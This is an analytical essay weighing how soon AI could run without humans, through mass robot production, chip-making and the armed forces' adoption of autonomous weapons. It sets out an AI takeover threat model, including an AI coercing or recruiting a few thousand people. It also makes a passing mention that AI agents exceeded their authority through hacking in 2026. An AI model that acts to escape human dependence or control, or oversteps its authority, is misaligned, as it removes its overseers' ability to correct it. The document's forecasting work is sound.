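In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep running and expanding even if every person died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

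Besides robots, Cotra's forecast allows for a second route to self-sufficient AI, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Anyone who agrees with her about robots but thinks this second route unlikely should expect self-sufficient AI later than she does.

### The arithmetic of a hundred million robots

Once somebody has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects that building 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots will take another 10 to 20 years, so other difficulties must account for most of his 50-year median. The scale-up estimate is easier to check, because companies already make humanoid robots and research firms count them.

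Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ, but all show very fast growth. For 2025, Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000 from the firm Omdia, while CGTN (2026) reports about 18,000 from another firm, IDC. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. IDC's figure for the same half-year was about 25,000, up 432%, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. Shipments doubled about every six months by TechNode's figures and about every five by IDC's.

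If makers produce *P* robots a year and output grows by a fraction *g* each year, they will be producing *T* a year after

*n* = log(*T* / *P*) / log(1 + *g*)

years. Cotra used 10,000 a year as a rough starting point. In the third quarter of 2026 makers shipped over 16,000, according to figures from Counterpoint Research in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), which is a rate of 64,000 a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach 100 million a year from each starting point. Its growth rates for existing robots come from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, and cover 2022 to 2025.

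| Growth in output | From 10,000 a year | From 64,000 a year | What has grown at about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 6 months | 7 years | 5 years | Humanoid robots |
| Doubling every 10 months | 11 years | 9 years | Four-legged robots |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 11 years | Slightly slower than IDC's forecast for humanoids from 2025 to 2030 |
| 40% a year | 27 years | 22 years | Launches of the Falcon 9 rocket (38%) |
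| Doubling every 98 months | 109 years | 87 years | Robotic arms |

Whether the climb from 64,000 takes decades therefore depends on the growth rate. It would take 20 years or more only if growth averaged 44% a year or less.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, provides some support for a rate that low. Brooks (2026), who made the Falcon 9 comparison, calculates in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the rocket's running total of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very high for any complex technology. The yearly number of four-legged robots has grown much faster, though, from a few thousand to about 81,000. Robotic arms have had the slowest growth, but they are an established product with limited uses, so they are a poor guide to a machine that could do most manual jobs.

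Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling either. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. To find out what would limit a serious expansion, they imagine that humanoids become capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited.

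New factories would take at best 6 to 9 months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for strength. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers of various types. Suppliers make about 3 million a year of one type, and at six of that type per robot, that is enough for only 500,000 humanoids, even if all of them went to humanoids. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output 10 to 30 times in response to such a shortage, since reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips. They call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

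If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million between 2034 and the start of 2037, six to nine years after the robots became good enough. New shortages could slow those last doublings. Growth could also be faster, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots. Their figures suggest that Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is somewhat cautious. Lee and Cotra disagree much more about when a good enough robot will exist and whether it could do everything.

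### Brains, hands and touch

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because their control software isn't good enough. If she is right, an AI that could control them well could use many robots that have already been built. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too, especially the hands.

The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from machines that people control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons now operate through robots. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. In each case a crude hand did skilled work because a capable person controlled it. Binder adds that a factory built for robots could mount a tool directly on an arm instead of gripping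 it with fingers.

Brooks gives the fullest case on the other side in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He explains that each human hand has about 17,000 receptors that detect light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a video from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

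Brooks's main argument is that robots lack good training data on touch. Speech recognition and image labelling improved enormously when software learned from huge collections of examples, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. Tesla and the robot company Figure are training humanoids largely on videos of people doing tasks, which Brooks argues leave out most of what a hand feels. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades, and predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic" beyond 2036.

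The match experiment only partly supports Brooks, because the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could make up for it by working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. When a reader asked about speed, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, and that robots trained by current methods won't learn the tasks at all. Binder's examples don't refute this stronger claim, because a surgeon or an amputee with a hook has usually spent years learning how objects behave in the hand. Whether an AI could learn the same things without touch data is still an open question.

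Robots could become common even if Brooks is right about hands. He expects plenty of them within fifteen years, with wheels for feet and simple grippers or suction cups for hands, and thinks people will still call them humanoids. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Brooks has an interest in the argument, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. Lee's view of hands isn't fully independent of Brooks's, since Lee said some of his ideas probably came from Brooks's essay.

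Brooks also objects that humanoids fall over. A walking robot balances by pumping energy into its legs, and when it falls, that energy can swing a metal limb into someone nearby. Doubling a robot's height multiplies the energy by at least eight, so he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one. This is a serious obstacle to using humanoids in homes and hospitals, but it would matter much less in the factories that self-sufficient AI would need, which would have no people in them.

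### Repairs, and the slow spread of earlier robots

Lee also worries about how long robot bodies last. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

A large robot fleet needs far more technicians if its robots break down often. Suppose 100 million robots each break down once a week and each repair takes a technician one working day. Each technician can then maintain five robots, so the fleet needs 20 million technicians. If the robots break down once a year instead, about 400,000 technicians are enough. Robots could eventually repair one another, but jobs like fixing a jammed elbow motor require dexterous hands.

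Lee's experience as a reporter makes him expect delays. Six years before the debate, he visited the company Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins.

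Driverless taxis have also taken longer than seemed likely. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. People still help the cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sometimes asked staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks guesses that perhaps 1,000 Waymo cars were on the road. He also says Waymo uses an app to pay people around $20 for small jobs, such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

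These cases are good evidence that a robot can work most of the time for years before it is reliable enough to run unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about how fast industry could expand afterwards, because neither business had both the demand and the freedom to operate that a robot able to do most factory work would have. Delivering lunch earns very little per trip, and a taxi has to be safe among pedestrians.

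Brooks thinks delays like these are normal. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he recounts that one of his own ideas took thirty years to start becoming practical. Human researchers set that pace, though. If human-level AI did the research, the thinking would go faster, but wear tests on a finger joint would still take as long as the joint took to wear out.

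### Chip factories and the last 1%

A self-sufficient AI would also have to make its own chips. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

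Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work would be profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to rediscover whatever is missing by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the work would be profitable. He suspects that chip makers have already automated the routine work, and that replacing the remaining staff might save money on salaries without making the factory run much faster. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, suggested that a shortage of trained people may be stopping companies from building more factories, in which case automation would be worth far more than the salaries it saves.

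Lee's thought experiment is most convincing if people vanish suddenly. In Cotra's forecast, AI first works alongside the experts for years and could record what they do. The less profitable parts of the supply chain are a bigger problem for her, because nobody has as strong a reason to train AI on every obscure component. She expects general-purpose robots to handle that work, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once, so this part of her case depends on her optimism about robots.

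Lee also expects the last few tasks in each job to be the hardest to automate. A specialised machine may do 99% of the work while a person loads it, frees a jam or climbs a telephone pole. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

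Both can be right, because Binder describes growth and Lee describes independence. An economy where people do only 1% of the work could become enormous, but it would still stop if they all died. Lee's point about geography also weakens Binder's calculation a little. If a mine in Chile occasionally needs a person, that person has to be there, so a spare worker in Ohio can't fill the gap.

Cotra and Lee therefore also disagree about how many people AI would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She can imagine millions of robots doing most of the work and only thousands of people doing the rest, perhaps wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them. Lee thinks such a society would still need tens of millions of people, but could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. The number matters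 because an AI might be able to coerce or recruit a few thousand people, but hardly tens of millions.

### An economy that manufactures its workers

Binder, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), makes the strongest case that expansion would be fast once AI could do people's jobs. He argues that there is little reason to build many more factories today because nobody would be free to work in them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also build robots to do the work, owners could put most of the output into more factories and robots, and growth would compound.

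Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output went to people instead of growth, it would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years.

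The first few years would be slower, because the economy starts with few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Annual robot production in the model rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is faster than Denain and Rivière think likely even after a surge in demand.

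Input-output tables have a good record for this kind of question. Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. But the economy he studied still had human workers. The tables show how much steel and electricity a mine uses, but not whether a robot could keep it running. Binder assumes that a robot could, reasoning that an AI able to do every remote job would have the skills to operate machinery. Lee and Brooks dispute this assumption, so Binder's calculation is best read as an estimate of what would happen if they are wrong.

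His example of a robot's economics shows how much depends on that assumption. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. The average humanoid sold in the first half of 2026 cost $29,600, close to the price in his example, but robots at that price can't yet replace the worker.

### What buyers do with the robots

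Both debaters named signs that would change their minds. Cotra wants to see robot hands improve, production of humanoids rise and robots take over more of the work of making chips and generating power. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee is watching how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers, even if the robots were unimpressive, would suggest to him that he was wrong.

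Humanoid robot shipments have risen rapidly, to over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, but few of those robots are replacing workers. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. By the first half of 2026, manufacturing's share had risen to 13% and warehousing and logistics' share to 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses together at over 70%, but commercial uses could include greeting visitors at a theme park. IT之家 reports that theme parks, shops and reception desks drove most of the growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether the robots were useful.

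Average robot prices don't yet show the steady fall in cost that Lee is looking for. Webtekno reports a fall in the average from $37,000 to $29,600, which seems to compare the first halves of 2025 and 2026. But IDC's totals for the whole of 2025, $440 million for 18,000 robots, give an average of about $24,000. Unless IDC has revised its figures, the average must have dropped to around $20,000 in late 2025 and then risen again. A change in the mix of small and full-sized robots could explain that, since the child-sized Unitree G1 sells for around $13,500.

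Makers' own forecasts also deserve some caution. In July, Agibot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). It shipped about 13,000 humanoids in the first nine months. Agibot also said that its first factory workstation took about four months to set up and later ones only one to two weeks. If that holds in other companies' factories, adoption could become much faster after the slow testing of 2026.

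Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. A share close to that would be much better evidence against Lee's view than another doubling of installations in theme parks.

Manufacturers have already started building robots, but the argument that the buildup would take decades assumes they would wait for human-level AI. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2032 and the safe period ends when manufacturers make 100 million robots a year. If output doubles every year from its 2026 level, they reach that rate in 2037, so the safe period lasts five years. If output grows 40% a year, they reach it in 2048, and the safe period lasts 16 years. To get several decades, a defender of premise 4 has to argue that robots will stay too clumsy or too fragile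 to be worth making in such numbers, and that human-level AI won't do much to fix these problems.

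## How fast armed forces build and adopt autonomous weapons

An army can use machines that would be no good in a factory, such as a small explosive drone that needs no fingers and only has to last for one flight. The slow progress of robot hands is therefore weak evidence for the military half of premise 4, that armed forces would need decades to build machines that use force and put AI in charge of them. Past arms programmes are better evidence, and they have taken from two years to more than twenty.

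### Slow programmes and fast ones

The F-35 fighter is a standard example of slow weapons procurement. The US Defense Department chose Lockheed Martin to develop it in October 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. The department approved full-rate production only in March 2024, when Lockheed had built around a thousand of the jets.

Missile submarines take even longer. The US Navy began formal development of its Columbia class in 2011. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) says that work on the first boat formally started in 2020 and should finish in 2031. It adds that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If AI-run forces arrived at this pace, an estimate of decades would be about right.

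American factories in the Second World War worked at a very different pace.

| Year | US military aircraft built (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,200 |
| 1940 | 6,000 |
| 1941 | 19,400 |
| 1942 | 47,800 |
| 1943 | 85,900 |
| 1944 | 96,300 |
| 1945 | 47,700 |

Output grew about 44-fold in five years, which is a doubling every 11 months. It fell in 1945 because the war ended.

The Manhattan Project had to invent the atomic bomb as well as build it. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion and employing around 125,000 people at the peak.

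Ukraine's drone industry has grown faster than either. Ukrainian officials say it made a few thousand drones in 2022 and roughly two million in 2024.

Complexity explains part of the difference between these cases. A Columbia submarine has to carry a crew and avoid detection over about forty years of service, so a fault that engineers find late is extremely expensive. If one cheap drone in ten fails, the operator launches another. But the atomic bomb was as new and difficult as anything in the F-35, and it took about three years to develop.

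Urgency can speed up weapons development. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of producing bomb fuel before anyone knew which would work, whereas a peacetime buyer would usually test one before paying for the next. The army also dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full-scale test of that design. Ukrainian drone makers test their products in combat and can learn within days what failed.

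The fast programmes also drew on existing industry. American car makers began making aircraft, and Ford's new plant at Willow Run was finishing about one bomber an hour by 1944. Several of the main wartime aircraft had flown before the United States entered the war. Ukraine bought motors, cameras and batteries that Chinese factories were already making for civilian customers. If civilian robot production keeps growing, a government that wanted robot soldiers would have a similar industrial base to draw on.

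A country at war can therefore produce simple machines in huge numbers within two to five years. But none of the fast programmes put a machine in charge of anything. Ukraine's drones were mostly remote-controlled in October 2025, according to Paul Scharre, the analyst who told Rodriguez that combat too fast for human thought was decades away.

### Why Scharre expects decades

Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the big change will come more in command and control than in the drones themselves. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because nobody can give orders to 10,000 people individually. Software might direct 10,000 drones as one force that attacks from several sides and adapts as the enemy moves. This coordination is much harder than sending out 10,000 drones that each find a target alone, and Scharre expects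 it to take several decades to spread along a whole front.

Armed forces are also cautious about new methods, he says, partly because they can't know what works until they fight. Cavalry officers, for example, were unenthusiastic about tanks. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point in an interview for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by OpenAI. He said that offering the military AI could be like putting a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut.

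Automated air defence supports the view that armed forces adopt autonomous weapons slowly. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had a mode that automatically detects and shoots down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. Forty years later, armed forces have seldom used such modes in combat, and machine control has not spread far beyond missile defence. In 2003, the American Patriot system fired on friendly forces in several incidents, which gave commanders a reason for caution.

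Scharre's forecast still supports premise 4 less than it seems to. He was predicting when the way wars are fought would change completely, and an AI could have dangerous authority over weapons well before that. He also attributes the delay to armed forces waiting for a war to show them what works. If he is right, a major war could bring about the change in a few years rather than the decades it would take in peacetime.

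### What the American rules require

The US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions.

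Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, mainly semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles.

The directive is looser than people often assume. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each attack, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the new version still doesn't define an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver matters for premise 4 because officials could skip the review, the slowest step, under the same conditions that made past programmes fast.

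The directive also excludes cyber weapons, although hacking is how AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026.

Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump told the armed forces in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 policy may no longer be current. In July, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

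### Programmes under way

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By the August 2025 deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. This was far short of its target, but new machines did reach the forces within two years.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 gave autonomous systems their own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion for them, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. This was only about 1.4% of the total request. Scharre puts AI's share of the defence budget at roughly 1% and doubts that the United States and China are in a spending race. He thinks their armed forces are competing to learn how to use the technology.

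On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January and that the command should have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also requires the armed services to create careers in robotics.

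The new command still has to get autonomous weapons into service, and it may face the usual delays. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) notes that the command may need Congress to grant the budget and purchasing powers it wants, and that most of the money will probably stay with the existing services.

Hegseth has shortened reviews more directly for weapons that shoot down drones. In a memorandum he signed on 28 September, he told lawyers to finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. He also required commanders to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers only defence against drones, but it shows how quickly officials can shorten a procedure once they see delay as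 a risk.

China's progress is harder to judge because it publishes a total for defence spending but no figure for autonomous weapons. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. A parade shows that prototypes exist, but not how many work or what they can do without an operator. Generous and colleagues think Chinese AI companies already work much more closely with the armed forces than American ones do.

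All this affects which start date to use for premise 4. If the American buildup began with Replicator in 2023 and takes twenty years, it will end in 2043. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, the safe period would last 11 years. If a war cut the buildup to five years, it would end in 2028, and there would be no safe period.

### Choosing targets and choosing strategy

An AI that only gives advice may have far more influence than a weapon that picks its own targets.

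| System | What the machine decides | What people decide | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled drone | How to stay in the air | The target and the attack | Most of Ukraine's drones in October 2025 |
| Automated air defence | Which incoming missiles to shoot, and when | Whether to switch it on | In service since the 1980s |
| Cooperating swarm | Targets, timing and the division of work | The aim and the limits | Scharre expects a shift over decades |
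| AI adviser | Which options to put before a commander | Whether to follow one | The Pentagon is building a network of such agents |
| AI in command | What to attack and when to stop | Nothing, once they have handed over control | No known example |

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to give AI a larger role, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than the possible future discussed in the doctrine.

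Strategy is harder to hand over to AI because nobody can test a strategic AI properly. Developers can test a self-driving car on the road, but Scharre points out that an AI has no good examples to learn from of what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the chance of such an attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. The system ran on bad data because Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to file reports, even meaningless ones.

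In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Lindsay (2025) argues that armed forces cannot automate the whole cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. In his view, sensors and weapons can handle much of it, but people have to supply the goals and values that guide a decision. He also estimates that the chance of AGI by 2041 is approximately zero, where AGI means one system that exceeds people at everything.

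His argument about values is a good reason not to give an AI command, but it doesn't show that nobody will. A commander with two minutes to decide may accept an AI's recommendation without considering whether the AI shares the country's values.

### Whether AI could shorten the work

These estimates assume that people do the research and engineering, but human-level AI could take over much of it. In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human ones, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a change comparable to going from horses and rifles to nuclear missiles.

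He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters, and puts the American-led coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but it lost more than 3,000 tanks in 100 hours of ground fighting, while the coalition lost 31. However, the coalition's advantage came from aircraft, sensors and guided bombs that it had already built and trained people to use, and a better weapon design is no help in battle until the weapon has been manufactured.

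Pruet and colleagues consider a similar speed-up more cautiously. If AI made progress in submarine detection ten times as fast by 2030, the field would advance a century's worth by 2040. The Columbia submarines might then be easy to find before the last of the twelve made its first patrol. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates. They say that researchers have made very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and have no sound way to project the effect.

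Generous and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the OpenAI paper, give examples of past leaps. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins in a structure-prediction contest rose from about 14% to 32%. They calculate that at that rate, researchers would not have reached the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved until the 2070s. AI also identified nearly 400,000 potentially stable new compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

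These results are impressive, but all of them are computer predictions. Somebody still has to make a compound, find out whether it is useful and turn it into armour. The paper's case is stronger for problems whose answers are cheap to check. By its estimate, AI could generate and test a thousand new methods for factoring large numbers, a route to breaking codes, in minutes and for a few hundred dollars. The attempts might then be worth paying for even if each had only a tiny chance of success.

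A simple formula shows why the kind of problem matters so much. If a programme takes *T* years, a share *p* of that time goes on work AI can do, and AI does it *k* times as fast, the new length is

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*).

The first Columbia-class submarine will take about 20 years, including nine years of work before construction. If AI did that work ten times as fast, the programme would still take almost 12 years, because building the submarine takes 11. To make the whole programme ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner's compressed century requires, AI would have to speed up the building too. Control software for drones that an army already owns could improve very quickly, because developing it is almost all design and testing.

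Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, reaches a similar conclusion in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage of making a weapon. Once AI supplies that thought cheaply, he expects the bottleneck to be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and battlefield data, because reasoning can't replace physical tests such as those done in a wind tunnel.

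Most of this could support premise 4, but following Lavelle's advice would undermine it. He wants the United States to expand test ranges and build flexible factories before AGI arrives, and to produce drones even while their software is imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. If governments did this, much of the slow physical work would be done by the time human-level AI exists. Lavelle suggests that military innovation could then take weeks instead of decades.

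Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that faster innovation would produce easy victories. Intelligence helps less against an opponent who acts unpredictably. If an attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to attack from the left or the right, the defender will guess wrong half the time, however clever it is. Opponents also adapt to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides now use jammers and simple nets against drones. Modern battles destroy equipment so quickly that an army run by AI would depend on how fast its factories could replace it.

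These are good reasons to doubt that the first country with AGI could quickly defeat another great power, especially one with nuclear weapons, but weaker reasons to expect a slow buildup. Weisiger thinks many of the benefits of speed will be available well before AGI, and constant losses would push each side to build more machines faster.

### Whether anyone would notice, or stop it

Premise 4 also assumes that outsiders would see the buildup. This is often true of large forces. American intelligence saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022 and shared the evidence with European allies. Scharre adds that drones over the front now make it very difficult to gather troops unseen.

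Software is much easier to hide than hardware. One country can count another's aircraft, but Scharre doesn't see how it could tell whose swarm software is better without fighting. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Governments have kept such discoveries secret before. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, years before academics published the idea.

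Even a huge programme can stay hidden from the people it affects. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945, although Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years. So a rival's intelligence service might notice a buildup that voters and most politicians miss.

The handover of targeting decisions to software may be the least visible part of adopting autonomous weapons. A remote-controlled drone looks the same after an update that lets it choose targets, so satellite images can show how many drones a military has but not whether people or software choose the targets. The Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public learned of it about two months later because Bloomberg obtained the document.

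People who noticed would still have to agree to stop. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors adopted machines that made faster but worse decisions. Scharre fears that each side would feel forced to keep up, as happened with high-speed share trading. Nobody can pause a war the way stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices swing too violently. Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

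Aschenbrenner thinks arms control would be very unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because a country that broke the agreement could gain a decisive lead within months. Pruet and colleagues show how much that belief matters by imagining a country that can either wait or attack the AI facilities of a rival that leads in AI. The country has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but attacking may seem safer if it expects the rival to gain overwhelming power suddenly. Suppose an attack would certainly work but would do the country 30 units of harm, while being dominated would do it 100. It should attack only if it thinks waiting carries a more than 30% chance of domination.

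Weisiger believes the real advantage of being first is small, so fear of a sudden defeat would be mistaken. But even if he is right, a government that believes Aschenbrenner will still hurry.

Rival governments have shown some restraint over military AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government had much reason to want a machine making that choice. A limit on drone swarms would be harder to negotiate because each side would be giving up a weapon it expects to need, and inspectors would have to examine secret software to check that the other side was complying.
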